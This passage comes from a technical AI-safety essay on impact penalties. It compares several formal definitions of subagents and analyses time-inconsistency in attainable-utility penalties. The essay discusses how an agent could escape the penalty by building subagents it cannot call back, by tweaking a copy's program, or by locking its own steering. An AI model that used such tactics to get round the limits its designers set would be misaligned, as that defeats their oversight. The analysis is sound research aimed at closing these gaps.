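| A walks to the button | 0.430 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.430 |
| A stays where it is | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Best that A can do | 0.430 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A's attainable utility is the largest value in the column that describes S. It is below 0.9 only in the column for the fixed robot. If S reacted to A's choice in either direction, A could get the button touched at once by doing whatever made S turn aside.

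*Internalizing* does the reverse, moving part of the environment's choice into the agent. If we internalize all four rules, the new agent chooses a rule for S and an action for A, which gives eight rows. Each of the four possible worlds appears in two rows, so deleting duplicates leaves the pair's original four options. The maximum is 0.9 again, and subtracting the baseline value gives the full joint excess power.

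But the order of operations matters. Garrabrant and colleagues also define *assuming*, which deletes columns. A designer who treats S's course as a known fact has in effect assumed the first column and deleted the other three. Internalizing S after that has no effect, because a single column leaves no choice to move, and the maximum stays at 0.430. The joint maximum depends on columns for things S will never do, so the table has to include them from the start.

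### Which way the relation runs

Armstrong calls the second robot, S, a subagent of the first, A. In the theory of Cartesian frames, both robots are subagents of the pair, and S is not a subagent of A.

We can show this with an equivalent test that appears on the reference page *cartesian frames definitions*. Write D = (Y, F, ⋆) for the larger agent's table. C is a subagent of D if, for every column e of C, we can find a column f of D and a pair of translations. One translation, g, turns C's options into D's options. The other, h, turns D's columns into C's columns and turns f into e. They have to agree on the resulting world for every option x and every column f′ of D:

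x · h(f′) = g(x) ⋆ f′

Suppose option x guarantees some result in C, so that every entry in its row is a world with that result. By the equation, every entry in row g(x) of D also appears in row x of C, so g(x) guarantees the same result in D. The larger agent can therefore guarantee anything its subagent can, as long as C has at least one column.

S can guarantee that something touches the button on the next move, and A can't, so S is not a subagent of A. If S did whatever A called out, A would in effect have all four of the pair's options, and S would be a subagent (as long as we don't count the call itself as part of the resulting world). So the formal relation holds for the obedient helper, whose abilities the penalty already covers, but not for the robot that nobody can call back. This is true beyond the example, because the proof shows that a formal subagent of A can never guarantee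 anything that A couldn't guarantee alone.

The relation also doesn't rank agents, because two agents can each be a subagent of the other. *Subagents of Cartesian Frames* describes a team whose leader can choose cake, choose pie or let a deputy decide. The leader is a subagent of the team. But if the leader commits to never delegating, the resulting agent picks cake or pie and has the same table as the team, so the team is also a subagent of the leader. This might suit Armstrong's case of a subagent that contains the agent, but a designer can't use ◁ to determine which of two systems serves the other.

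Internalizing is more useful to a designer than the subagent relation itself, because it gives an exact way to compute joint power once someone has decided what to internalize. The theory sets no limit on that decision. It even includes a universal superagent, which has one option for every possible world and has every other agent as a subagent. A designer can internalize the woman's choices, her robot's choices or the wind's behavior by the same steps, and the algebra provides no basis for preferring one over another.

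### Causal ancestry

On a simpler account, based on history, S is a subagent of A if A could have followed a different policy in the past under which S would now be absent or behave differently.

This definition does separate the two robots standing side by side. If the first robot had done nothing, the robot it sent would be missing and the woman's would still be there. The definition also doesn't require that A be able to call S back, so it includes the fixed robot that a definition based on present control leaves out.

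Unfortunately, it includes almost everything else the first robot has affected. If influence can spread by one tile a turn, it may have reached 145 tiles after eight turns and 841 after twenty. Not everything in that area will be different, but a robot that works all day will have opened doors, moved chairs and given its owner a free afternoon. The doors, the chairs, the owner and the woman whose path the robot cleared would all count.

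Events can also depend on what an agent doesn't do. In *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015), Armstrong imagines an alien agent on an asteroid that will reshape the solar system if and only if it detects no subagent on Earth. He meant the example as a warning that definitions can have gaps of this kind. Under a definition based on causal ancestry, the alien is the first robot's subagent, even if the robot has never heard of it, because what the alien does depends on what the robot does.

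A narrower definition could require A to have changed S's policy, not just its circumstances. That would exclude the woman, who follows the same rule for getting to the button whether or not there are crates in her way. But it would include anyone the robot had taught a new skill. It would also exclude a borrowed robot that A places beside the button, since its program hasn't changed.

Ancestry can also miss a system that the agent clearly started. Suppose the first robot switches on the second at noon, and a timer would have switched it on at noon anyway. The second robot would behave the same way without the first robot, or without the timer, so it depends on neither. The philosopher David Lewis discusses such cases of *redundant causation* in *Causation As Influence*. He had long defended an analysis of causation in terms of what would have happened otherwise. He concedes that these cases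 defeat the simplest form of that analysis, and that he has again changed his mind about how to repair it. A penalty based on causal dependence has the same problem.

Earlier in 2015, Armstrong's *Detecting agents and subagents* had sketched a more selective way to trace subagents. It considers a snapshot of the world at one moment and an observer whose only aim is to gather resources. The observer can pass a limited amount of information from the snapshot to a copy of itself that is able to act. What it would choose to pass on is the important part of the snapshot, and this will almost certainly include any powerful agent that has just started up. In a variant, the observer can instead change a few details of the snapshot, and the test is which details it would change.

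Armstrong would find subagents by tracking importance over time. If it suddenly drops in one place and rises in another, the first agent may have created a second. The method can also distinguish a subagent that the first agent still controls from one that it doesn't, because changing the first agent's goal is very valuable to the observer only if that agent still controls the subagent. This is the distinction that matters for a gains penalty, and causal ancestry doesn't capture it.

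Armstrong recognized that the definition might fail if an agent made its behavior depend on the position of every atom in the solar system, since every atom would then become important. He proposed asking how important the atoms would be if the agent were absent. A reader objected that he had defined powerful things, not agents, and Armstrong himself called the idea very preliminary. The objection seems right, though it matters less if the aim is only to prevent catastrophes. An observer who wants resources would have no interest in a robot one move from a button, but would be very interested in a scientist who makes a great discovery with the agent's help. Importance would seem to jump from the agent to her just as it would to a machine.

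### The six conditions

Cartesian frames and plain causal ancestry do badly on the same two conditions, the ones that keep bystanders out.

| Condition | Cartesian frames | Causal ancestry |
|---|---|---|
| Counts systems with fixed programming | Yes, if the table has columns for other conduct | Yes, if the agent set them going |
| Leaves out ordinary causes | No, a designer can internalize the wind | No |
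| Leaves out people with their own ends | No | Only those the agent hasn't affected |
| Doesn't rest on features that are cheap to change | Only if the agent can't redraw the table | Partly: the past is fixed, but a backup cause can hide a subagent |
| Comes with alternative policies | No, it needs them as an input | Suggests the ones the agent could have given the system |
| The agent can compute it | Only for small tables | Only with a good model of what would have happened |

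The tables get large very quickly. If the robots choose from five actions on each of eight turns, and the table has a column for every response function, as in the small example, the number of columns would have more than two million digits.

Ancestry selects systems and internalizing measures what they add, so a designer could combine them by internalizing whatever depends on the agent's past actions and then taking the maximum. This gives an exact calculation and a list of systems to apply it to, but the list is still wrong. In the button example, the proposal handles S correctly. The first robot sent S, so S's policy moves to the agent's side and the penalty rises to cover the pair. But if the first robot has cleared the woman's path, its past actions affect her too, and the proposal internalizes her choices along with S's. The robot would again incur a penalty for helping her.

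### Who draws the table

Even with the right list, Cartesian frames face a more basic objection. The theory describes how one table relates to another once both are given, but for a robot on a tiled floor, somebody has to construct the table by finding an agent, its options and its environment in the physical world before any of the definitions apply.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), which Garrabrant wrote with Abram Demski, contrasts two kinds of agent. The first resembles AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model, in which an agent and a separate environment take turns: the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The second is part of the world it reasons about, and it has to guard against its own thinking producing intelligent subsystems with different goals. According to the Alignment Newsletter's summary of that work, there is no sharp line between an agent and its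 environment.

Garrabrant replies in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* that a frame is only one way of dividing up the world, and that the theory should make the exact division matter less. Older models start from an agent's outputs, so someone has to decide whether a speaker's output is the movement of her mouth or the words she says. Garrabrant starts from the facts an agent can force to be true or false. A speaker can force facts about both her mouth and her words, so the choice matters much less. Likewise, we needn't decide whether the second robot's output is the turn of its wheels or the touch on the button.

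This helps define an agent's boundary, but helps less with choosing the columns, as one of Garrabrant's examples shows. An agent deciding whether to carry an umbrella controls whether it carries one, because it can guarantee either outcome. Now add a column in which a meteor hits the Earth before the agent is born. No row can guarantee an umbrella any longer, so the agent controls nothing. Garrabrant recovers the sensible answer by assuming there is no meteor, but this again requires someone to choose the columns. Probabilities would reduce the problem, since an unlikely meteor would barely change an expected value, but Garrabrant and colleagues leave probability to later work.

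Other researchers have tried to start from the world instead of the table. Kenton's discovery procedure still needs someone to supply the variables, but *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, goes further. Its agents hold joint hypotheses about physical states and computations, and different hypotheses can describe the physical states in different terms. An operation called the *bridge transform* then determines, roughly, which computations the physical universe is carrying out. One can therefore locate an agent in the world by finding where its program runs.

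If that works, it could replace some of the modeler's judgment. A designer could look for the second robot's program without first deciding which matter makes up the robot, and scattered pieces of code would be no harder to find in principle than code on one machine. It might also distinguish the robot from the boulder, which runs no program in any useful sense, although Armstrong's rocks with water running through them would remain a borderline case. But a list of running programs would show only the program the second robot currently has, and the joint maximum depends on what the robot would do with a different one.

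## Which alternative policies the counterfactual should allow

Even with a complete and correct list of subagents, a designer must choose which policies the second robot, S, could have followed instead of its own before calculating joint excess power, because the joint maximum is taken over those policies. In the button example, this choice alone can put the joint attainable utility anywhere from 0.430, which leaves nothing to penalize, to 0.9.

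### What a robot could have done and a boulder couldn't

Deciding which alternative policies to allow is hard because Armstrong left open how a robot bound by its program differs from a boulder bound by its momentum. If we can't sensibly suppose that the boulder had turned towards the button, it is unclear why we can suppose that S had.

But the same reasoning applies to the first robot, A. Its program also determines what it does, yet attainable utility is still a maximum over every policy A might follow. A designer who allowed S no alternatives because its program is fixed would have to allow A none either. Attainable utility would then be a forecast of what A will do, and the penalty would no longer measure power. So a fixed program isn't a good enough reason to rule out alternatives.

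What we think an object could have done depends on what we keep in place while we imagine the change.

| What we keep in place | Joint attainable utility with the robot | With the boulder |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.430 | 0.430 |
| Everything except the program | 0.9 | 0.430 |
| Only the position | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The middle row is probably what most people have in mind. An engineer can replace a robot's software without changing its hardware, but nobody can do anything similar to a boulder. This answers Armstrong's question as long as we can tell which part of an object is its program. That is easy for a computer, harder for a clockwork toy whose path depends on the shape of a metal disc inside it, and harder still for Armstrong's rocks with water running through them, where the program, if there is one, is the arrangement of the rocks.

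The mathematics of causal models doesn't settle this either. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, use models in which most variables come with a rule that gives their value, but a decision variable has no rule until a policy supplies one. They note that the decision then becomes an ordinary variable. A model of the tiled floor that includes S's program therefore treats S's course and the boulder's course as the same kind of thing, and nothing in the model shows that S's course was once a decision variable.

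### Four sets of alternatives

A designer could choose among at least four sets of alternative policies. The table gives the joint attainable utility under each set for S, for a boulder that A pushed, and for the woman whose path A cleared. Each of the three is one move from the button and on course to pass it, while A is eight moves away. We assume that all three are on the list of subagents, whether or not they belong there.

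| Policies the counterfactual allows | Second robot | Boulder | Woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the actual one | 0.430 | 0.430 | 0.430 |
| Those A could still install | 0.590 if S waits | 0.430 | 0.430 |
| Those A could have installed at the start | 0.9 | 0.430 | 0.430 |
| Any mapping from observations to movements | 0.9 | 0.9, if it counts as having movements | 0.9 |

If the counterfactual allows only the actual policy, the penalty is the one designers already have. They don't have to guess what anything could have done, but the penalty leaves out all the power that the joint maximum was supposed to capture.

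The counterfactual could also allow policies that A could still install in S, but A's own maximum already includes these, because installing a policy is something A could do. Suppose A can send S a new program by radio, which takes four turns, and S waits where it is in the meantime. S then needs one more move, so the reward is worth 0.9⁵ = 0.590 and the excess power is 0.160. The ordinary penalty would also be 0.160, without any definition of subagent.

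This figure also depends on practical details that have little to do with how dangerous S is. If S keeps rolling while A sends the program, it is five moves from the button by the time it can turn around. The whole operation then takes nine turns and is worth 0.387, so A would do better to walk, and the figure returns to 0.430. Even if S waits, the figure drops as reprogramming gets slower:

| Turns needed to reprogram S | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 or more |
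|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint attainable utility | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.590 | 0.478 | 0.430 |

A robot that takes seven turns to reprogram adds nothing to the penalty. This is the criterion of present control again, with the same fault. The harder it is to change the second robot's behavior, the less of its power the penalty counts.

The designer could instead allow the policies that A *could have installed* when it made S. Armstrong seems to have had this in mind when he remarked that S could turn towards the button when next to it, and that A could have programmed S to do so. For example, A could have installed the program "follow this course as far as the present tile, then turn aside". With that program, the reward is worth 0.9 and the excess power is the full 0.470.

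We should allow only programs that, like this one, match everything S has done so far. If a program sent S straight to the button from the beginning, S might have touched it several turns ago, and we would no longer be measuring what the pair could do from the present state.

That restriction also separates the robot from the boulder. A could have pushed the boulder in another direction, but no push would have sent it to the tile beside the button and then around a corner. A incurs no penalty for helping the woman, even if somebody has put her on the list by mistake. A cleared her path but didn't choose how she would walk, so the calculation allows her only her own policy. For an employee, the set would contain what he would have done under other instructions from A, which is roughly the part of his behavior that ought to count.

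The obvious failure is a robot that A borrowed with its program already installed. If A only set S down near the button, A never had another program to install, and the figure is 0.430. We could include the other robots that A might have borrowed, but then it is hard to exclude the other doors that A might have opened. A designer would also have to define what counts as installing a policy. Writing a program does, and teaching somebody to read presumably doesn't, but persuading a thousand people to repeat a slogan is a less clear case.

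The widest of the four sets contains any mapping from observations to movements. Reinforcement learning defines A's policies this way, so it seems fair to define S's the same way. S has five possible actions on each turn, one of which touches the button, so the figure is 0.9 regardless of who made or programmed S.

An engineer could read a robot's observations and movements off its parts list. A boulder has no such list, but a designer could still describe the slope beneath it as its observation and the next tile as its movement. If that description lets the boulder roll onto any neighboring tile, it scores 0.9 too, and so would a dead leaf. The woman scores 0.9 because she is physically able to walk to the button, whatever she wants to do. With this set of alternative policies, a single mistake in the list of subagents is enough for A to be penalized for helping her.

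Carey and colleagues faced a similar choice in their work on incentives. An earlier definition counted an agent as having an incentive to influence anything it would change if it had magical powers. By that standard, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, although it has no means of doing so. Carey and colleagues replaced this with a definition that covers only what the agent's decision can affect. In their example, a lecturer decides whether to put a lecture online. Her decision affects how many students attend but not how many are ill, so she has an incentive to control attendance but not illness.

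The widest set of policies permits magic in this sense, because it includes S turning aside, which nothing A does now could bring about. If we look only at what A can affect, the answer depends on which of A's decisions we consider. A's present decisions cannot affect the button by changing S's course, but its decisions when it wrote the program could.

Whether it is right to credit the pair with 0.9, when nobody can now make S turn, depends on why a designer would measure abilities. One good reason is that designers don't trust their forecasts of what A will do. They have as much reason to distrust their forecasts of S, because nobody can tell from S's wheels what its program will do on the next tile, whereas anybody can see where a boulder is going. So perhaps the set should contain every policy that, for all the designers know, S might have. This would still count S, borrowed or not, but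 not the boulder.

However, A has to calculate the penalty, not the designers. Since A wrote the program, it can predict exactly what S will do. Given what A knows, the set shrinks to the actual policy and the figure falls to 0.430. To use their own ignorance instead of A's knowledge, the designers would have to build it into the penalty in advance, which would still require them to specify a set of policies.

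### Changing a policy in a causal game

Two formal theories describe what it means to change a policy and what else changes with it. The first, causal games, comes from *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023). A causal game is a diagram of causes and effects that includes the decisions and payoffs of several agents. Each decision has a *policy variable*, written Π, whose value is the rule the agent uses to decide. This is the mechanism variable used earlier in a test for agency. Arrows between policy variables show whose policy depends on whose.

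Hammond and colleagues illustrate the theory with a worker who wants a job. Half of workers are hard-working and the rest are lazy. Getting a job adds 5 to a worker's payoff, and going to university subtracts 1 if he is hard-working and 2 if he is lazy. The firm can see whether a worker has a degree, but not whether he is lazy. It gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away.

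Suppose that every worker is forced to go to university. If the firm doesn't know, it keeps its old policy. That policy could be to reject anyone with a degree, which is stable when nobody goes to university, so the worker's expected payoff could be as low as −1.5. If the firm knows beforehand, it realizes that a degree is no longer informative. Hiring everyone is then better for the firm than hiring no one, and the worker's expected payoff is 3.5. Hammond and colleagues call a change *post-policy* if the agents have already chosen their policies, and *pre-policy* if they can still adapt to it.

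The distinction gives an exact description of what is missing from an impact penalty. The response function σ is an arrow from A's policy variable to S's. Let Rₖ be the discounted amount of the k-th auxiliary reward from the present state, and let do(Π = π) mean that we set a policy variable to π by hand and delete every arrow into it. The two attainable utilities are then

A alone: max over π_A of E[ Rₖ | do(Π_A = π_A) ]

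the pair: max over π_A and π_S of E[ Rₖ | do(Π_A = π_A, Π_S = π_S) ]

In the first line, the arrow σ remains, so σ determines what S does and the result is 0.430. In the second, setting S's policy by hand deletes the arrow, and the result is 0.9.

This is a precise version of the counterfactual Armstrong wanted, but it doesn't choose a set of alternatives, because the modeler has to specify the actions and observations first. Once those are specified, Hammond and colleagues let a policy variable be any rule for getting from observations to actions, including a random one, so by default they use the widest of the four sets. They also pair each variable that nobody decides, such as the worker's temperament, with a similar variable that an experimenter can set by hand. We could therefore "change the policy" of the boulder by an operation as well defined as the one for S, and the arithmetic is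 the same whether the diagram shows the boulder as a decision or as an event.

The counterfactual must also specify whether other agents learn of a policy change before choosing their own policies. Suppose the robots' owner would cover the button if she learned that S had a program to touch it. If the calculation assumes she doesn't know about the change to S's policy, the joint figure is 0.9. If it assumes she learns of the change in time to cover the button, the pair does best when S's program is left alone and A walks, and the figure is 0.430. Earlier work on causal games assumed that either every agent knows of a change before choosing a policy or none does. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, let each agent know about some changes and not others. They also proved that every intervention is a combination of four basic ones, one of which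 is fixing a policy variable.

Their result lets a designer write down either version of the owner's case but doesn't settle which to use. The version in which she is uninformed seems safer, because otherwise her vigilance would lower the pair's penalty, and an agent could reduce its penalty by working near watchful people.

### Changing a decision procedure

The second theory starts from a puzzle in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017). An agent and her psychological twin, who thinks exactly as she does, sit in separate rooms, and each must choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

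According to causal decision theory, the agent should consider only what her own act brings about. Her act can't affect the other room, and she is $1,000 better off defecting whatever her twin does, so she defects. Her twin reasons the same way, and both get $1,000. According to functional decision theory, she should consider what would happen if her decision *procedure* had a different result. Since her twin uses the same procedure, the twin's choice would change too, so she cooperates and both get $1,000,000.

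Yudkowsky and Soares compare the twins to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both are working out 6288 + 1048, both will display 7336, although neither affects the other. They say the two displays *subjunctively depend* on the same function. If both calculators happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, and buying a green one instead wouldn't have changed the color of the other. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe who copies down a calculator's display would have written something else if the display had been different.

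Causal decision theory evaluates an action a by do(ACT = a), where ACT is what the agent's body does. Functional decision theory instead uses do(FDT(P, G, x) = a), where FDT(P, G, x) is the output of the decision procedure given the agent's beliefs P, a graph G of what depends on what, and observations x. *Cheating Death in Damascus* explains that, as a result, everything that runs the same function changes together in the scenarios a functional decision theory agent imagines.

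Functional decision theory is a disputed account of rational action, but a designer could use its counterfactual in a penalty without accepting the theory. Changing A's procedure would then change every system that depends on it, so the designer would not have to list the subagents beforehand.

### An exact copy and a purpose-built machine

We can test both theories by replacing S with an exact copy of A. The copy is one move from the button, but it runs A's floor-sweeping program and will pass the button without touching it.

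| Second system, one move from the button | Causal game, changing A's policy | Causal game, changing both policies | Changing A's decision procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of A | 0.430 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Dissimilar machine that A built to carry parcels | 0.430 | 0.9 | 0.430 |

A causal game counts either machine as a subagent if the designer sets that machine's policy variable by hand, and not otherwise.

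Functional decision theory does better with the copy. If the procedure's answer were "go to the red button", the copy would go there too, arriving on the next move. But this works only if we change the whole policy. The copy is on a different tile and observes different things, so changing only the procedure's output for what A observes now wouldn't change the copy's next move. Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a footnote that they prefer a version of the theory that considers whole policies, and that this matters in some multi-agent problems. The button example appears to be one of them.

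The second system needn't be a perfect copy. In the standard example, a predictor has an accurate model of the agent and is right 99% of the time. If S had such a model of A and did whatever it expected A to do in S's place, changing A's procedure to one that heads for the button would be worth 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.430 = 0.895.

The parcel carrier contains neither a copy nor a model of A. It follows a short list of movements that would stay the same whatever A's procedure now recommended. Functional decision theory therefore misses the standard case of uncounted power.

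We might try to make the counterfactual affect the parcel carrier by changing A's procedure from the start, because that procedure produced the carrier's list of movements. A different procedure might have produced a different list, but it would also have changed everything else A did. Suppose there is no second robot, and A has stood still for five turns, eight moves from the button. With a different procedure from the start, A would now be three moves away, and its attainable utility would be 0.729. The usual baseline is 0.430, so A would have an excess power of 0.299 even though it has done nothing.

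Rewriting the past in the baseline as well is worse, because the penalty would then always be zero. The best that A could have achieved by acting differently from the start doesn't depend on what A actually did, so the two figures would always be equal. To avoid both results, we would have to keep A's past movements fixed and change only the program it wrote for S. But we can't single out the policies A could have installed in S without first deciding that S is the subagent.

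Using functional decision theory can also count too much. If the woman buys a robot of the same model as A, her robot runs the same procedure, so the calculation includes what it could do. The inaction baseline would cancel this out if she would have bought the robot anyway. But if her robot stands one move from the button in both states, the figure is 0.9 in both, and A's own approach to the button no longer adds to the penalty.

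A more basic problem is deciding when two machines run the same procedure. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* argues that there is no real fact about whether a physical process implements a particular algorithm, and that functional decision theory's recommendations can depend on arbitrarily small changes to the world. The problem also arises well outside decision theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* separates the mathematical study of algorithms from the question of which physical systems carry them out, and considers whether every physical system computes something. If every system does, we can't exclude the boulder on the grounds that it runs no program.

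One reply to the critique is that people who reason with probabilities already accept that a problem can be represented in many ways, so they might accept that these counterfactuals are partly subjective too, but that more indeterminacy is still worse. It is especially bad for an impact penalty, because a small change to the copy's program could make it a "different" procedure and lower the joint figure from 0.9 to 0.430. An agent has a reason to make any such change if it would lose less from the change than from the penalty the change avoids.

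Yudkowsky and Soares say that their equation works only if somebody supplies the graph G, and that nobody yet knows how to work out such a graph from observation and experiment. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. A critical essay on functional decision theory goes further, calling the theory too underspecified to give any real recommendations.

They also considered a variant closer to an impact penalty, in which the agent asks how well it would do with a *different* procedure. This avoids supposing that a fixed mathematical function gives an output it doesn't give. But they concluded that the variant is no easier, because the agent must still work out what its copies and predictors would do if its present procedure behaved differently.

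The two theories may be closer than they look. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) applies diagrams with policy variables to decision theories, and *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) is more recent work on the connection. In such a diagram, we could draw arrows from one shared policy variable to the decisions of both A and its copy. Changing that variable would change both robots' decisions, as functional decision theory requires. The parcel carrier would need its own policy variable, which someone would have to choose to include.

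### When the response depends on optimization

All of this assumes that σ is a well-defined rule. A commenter on Armstrong's work doubted that it always is. In some of Armstrong's examples, the second system responds to whether A is currently maximizing the auxiliary reward. But which policy maximizes that reward depends on how the second system responds, so the definition seems circular. The commenter suggested that Armstrong either use modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, or prove that the rule has a non-circular implementation.

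The button example justifies the worry. Suppose S's rule is "touch the button if and only if A is not maximizing the button reward", and A can either walk to the button or stay where it is.

| What we assume is A's best policy | What S then does | What A's best policy turns out to be |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | Passes if A walks (0.430), touches if A stays (0.9) | Stay |
| Stay | Touches if A walks (0.9), passes if A stays (0) | Walk |
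| Both equally good | Passes in either case (0.430 and 0) | Walk |

Every assumption contradicts itself, so A has no best policy and no attainable utility. If we reverse the rule, so that S touches the button if and only if A *is* maximizing the reward, all three assumptions are consistent. A's attainable utility is 0.9 in each case, but nothing determines which policy earns S's help. Hammond and colleagues allow for both cases in causal games. When policies depend on each other in a loop, a game may have many solutions or none, so Hammond and colleagues answer questions about the game with a set of values instead of one. A penalty needs a single number, so a designer could take the largest value in the set, unless the set is empty.

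Armstrong first answered that A knows S's policy because A programmed it, so A can work out how S would react. S could run the same calculation to check whether A is maximizing the reward. He added that A could let S read its mind. The commenter objected that mind-reading violates the assumption that an agent is separate from its environment, so nobody can yet reason about it formally.

Armstrong then gave a simpler and better answer. S can respond to how A moves, without knowing anything about maximization. Suppose S stops if A starts walking towards the button, and otherwise continues past the button. S never touches the button, so walking is worth 0.430 to A and staying is worth nothing. Since walking is the best policy, S in effect responds to whether A is maximizing the reward, even though its rule depends only on A's movements. Armstrong also thought that choosing the right rollouts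 would remove the problem anyway.

This answers the commenter's challenge to show that a rule without circularity exists, and it holds beyond Armstrong's example. A machine that reacts only to what A has done so far gives a definite result for every policy of A, so we can calculate A's attainable utility first and then determine which policy was best. No such machine could follow the contradictory rule in the table, so a robot given that rule would do something other than what it requires.

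The answer doesn't cover two systems that inspect each other's programs. If A's program is "do whatever S's program will do" and S's is "do the opposite of A", no pair of actions satisfies both. A theorem of Stephen Kleene's shows how to build programs that contain accurate descriptions of themselves, but such descriptions wouldn't make these two rules consistent. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the theorem to show that self-reference is harmless in itself. Their procedure relies on this, since its model of the world includes a variable for its own output.

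The joint maximum avoids most of this trouble. It sets both policies directly, so there is no response function to define, and the result is the largest value in the table of combinations, 0.9. The definition can become circular again only if the set of alternatives includes rules like "touch the button unless A's policy is the best one", which don't specify S's movements until somebody has worked out which policy is best. Limiting the set to mappings from observations to movements excludes these rules, as long as neither robot can observe the other's program.

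## When an agent restricts its own future policy

The set of alternative policies matters even when there is only one robot, because that robot can change which policies it is able to follow. Armstrong came to see this as the general problem. A penalty on attainable utility depends on what the agent could do in future, so the agent can lower the penalty by restricting itself, whether with a physical restraint, a rule in its program, or a door it closes behind itself. A second system only makes such limits easier to adjust. Armstrong told Turner that an agent able to restrict itself can in effect redefine its own attainable utility. Turner basically agreed, and wondered whether some design would give the agent no incentive to do this.

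Suppose the first robot is now the one passing the red button, one move away from it. Its attainable utility is 0.9 and the inaction baseline is 0.430, so its excess power is 0.470. The robot then locks its steering so that it can only go straight or stand still. It is still on the same tile, but it can no longer touch the button, so its attainable utility and any penalty on gains both drop to zero.

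A penalty on losses would still apply, since zero is below the baseline. The robot can avoid that penalty too by using a lock that opens by itself after seven turns. Its best way to the button is then to wait seven turns and step aside, which is worth 0.9⁸ = 0.430. Its excess power is exactly zero, whether the penalty covers gains, losses or both. Excess power also stays at zero as the robot walks on, because after *k* turns the lock has 7 − *k* turns left and the button is 1 + *k* moves away, so the robot always needs eight turns.

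In Armstrong's example, a robot that cannot change direction while walking can go past the red button and reach the blue one in nine turns, instead of following the winding corridor, which takes 28. It finishes its task sooner and incurs no penalty on gains, without using a second robot.

### Ulysses at the mast

Armstrong compared an agent to a man chaining himself to a mast when it arranges for a second system to hold it back. The comparison comes from the story of Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens sing but expected the song to lure him into danger. He had his companions tie him to the mast and told them to resist when he tried to get free.

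The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) discusses the story alongside more ordinary cases, such as a worker who means to save for retirement but prefers some small luxury every payday. In each case, the person ranks the same options differently at different times. This is called *time inconsistency*. For the worker, the value of a small reward rises so steeply as it gets close that it exceeds the value of a larger, later one.

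The robot's discounting can't produce such a reversal, because with a constant γ each turn of waiting multiplies both values by the same number and leaves their order unchanged. Any inconsistency in the robot must therefore come from the penalty.

In *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*, part of his sequence *Subagents and impact measures*, Armstrong argued that impact penalties using either baseline make an agent time-inconsistent. By his definition, a time-inconsistent agent would give up some reward now to limit its own choices later. He considers this a defect because the environment could exploit it to extract reward from the agent for nothing.

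In Armstrong's example, a robot is eight moves from a blue button, which it has to touch, and seven moves from a red one, which supplies the auxiliary reward. The direct route to the blue button passes within three moves of the red one. A longer route takes 46 moves and never comes closer to the red button than seven. The robot can also, without losing any time, block itself from moving south for a number of turns, which prevents it from completing any route to the red button during those turns. The penalty is attainable utility preservation with stepwise inaction. Armstrong leaves the rewards as symbols. In the table below, the blue reward is 1, the red reward is 0.88 and the block lasts 31 turns.

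| Plan | Task reward | Total penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk directly | 0.430 | 0.441 | −0.011 |
| Take the long way | 0.008 | 0.767 | −0.759 |
| Block itself, then walk directly | 0.430 | 0.396 | 0.034 |

(The long way has the largest penalty because it leads up to 30 moves away from the red button, and this penalty covers losses as well as gains.)

Without the block, the robot does better by staying put than by walking directly. Once it has blocked itself, it has already incurred the only penalty, and walking is better than staying by 0.430. Blocking itself therefore reverses how the robot ranks the two options.

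Armstrong sums the penalties without discounting them, and his result is sensitive to this. If we discount them like the reward, walking directly is worth 0.117 and the 31-turn block is no longer worthwhile. But a 12-turn block still covers the whole walk, has a smaller penalty of its own, and gives a result of 0.191. The incentive therefore survives, though the robot has to choose the block's length more carefully.

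Changing the baseline doesn't remove this incentive either. The starting-state and inaction baselines always compare the robot with one that is seven moves from the red button, so the robot gains by making sure it can never reach the button in fewer than seven turns.

Armstrong noted that the robot differs from Ulysses, whom the ropes held back when he tried to get free. The robot would not go south anyway, so the block never stops it from doing anything. The block restrains only the hypothetical robot in the calculation, which heads for the red button as fast as it can.

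A closer comparison may be the *toxin puzzle*, which the encyclopedia takes from the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a mild poison the next afternoon. You get the money in the morning, whether or not you later drink. Like the robot's penalty, the payment depends on what you are disposed to do rather than on what you do. People find the offer hard to accept because they know they will have no reason to drink. Kavka's rules exclude devices that would force them to, but no such rule prevents the robot from locking its steering.

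Turner commented that this inconsistency points to a key problem in impact measurement. He thought that solving it without bringing back older problems, such as the agent putting the rescued vase back on the belt, would bring researchers much closer to dealing with subagents. He added that the incentive is sometimes good, because an agent may settle for gaining narrow, specialized power instead of general power.

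### Where the incentive comes from

The stepwise baseline resets every turn, which makes it an obvious suspect. Armstrong (2020), in *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, concluded that it isn't responsible. He wrote the penalty as a function

f(μ, A, s, s′)

where μ is the environment, A here stands for the set of actions available to the agent, s is the present state and s′ is the baseline state. If the penalty doesn't depend on A, it is an ordinary reward that depends on the state of the world, and an agent that maximizes an ordinary reward gains nothing by limiting its later choices. Stepwise inaction only adds the previous state to the list, which changes nothing important. The trouble comes from A, which enters through the maximum over the agent's policies. Relative reachability therefore creates the same incentive, and twenty billion questions doesn't.

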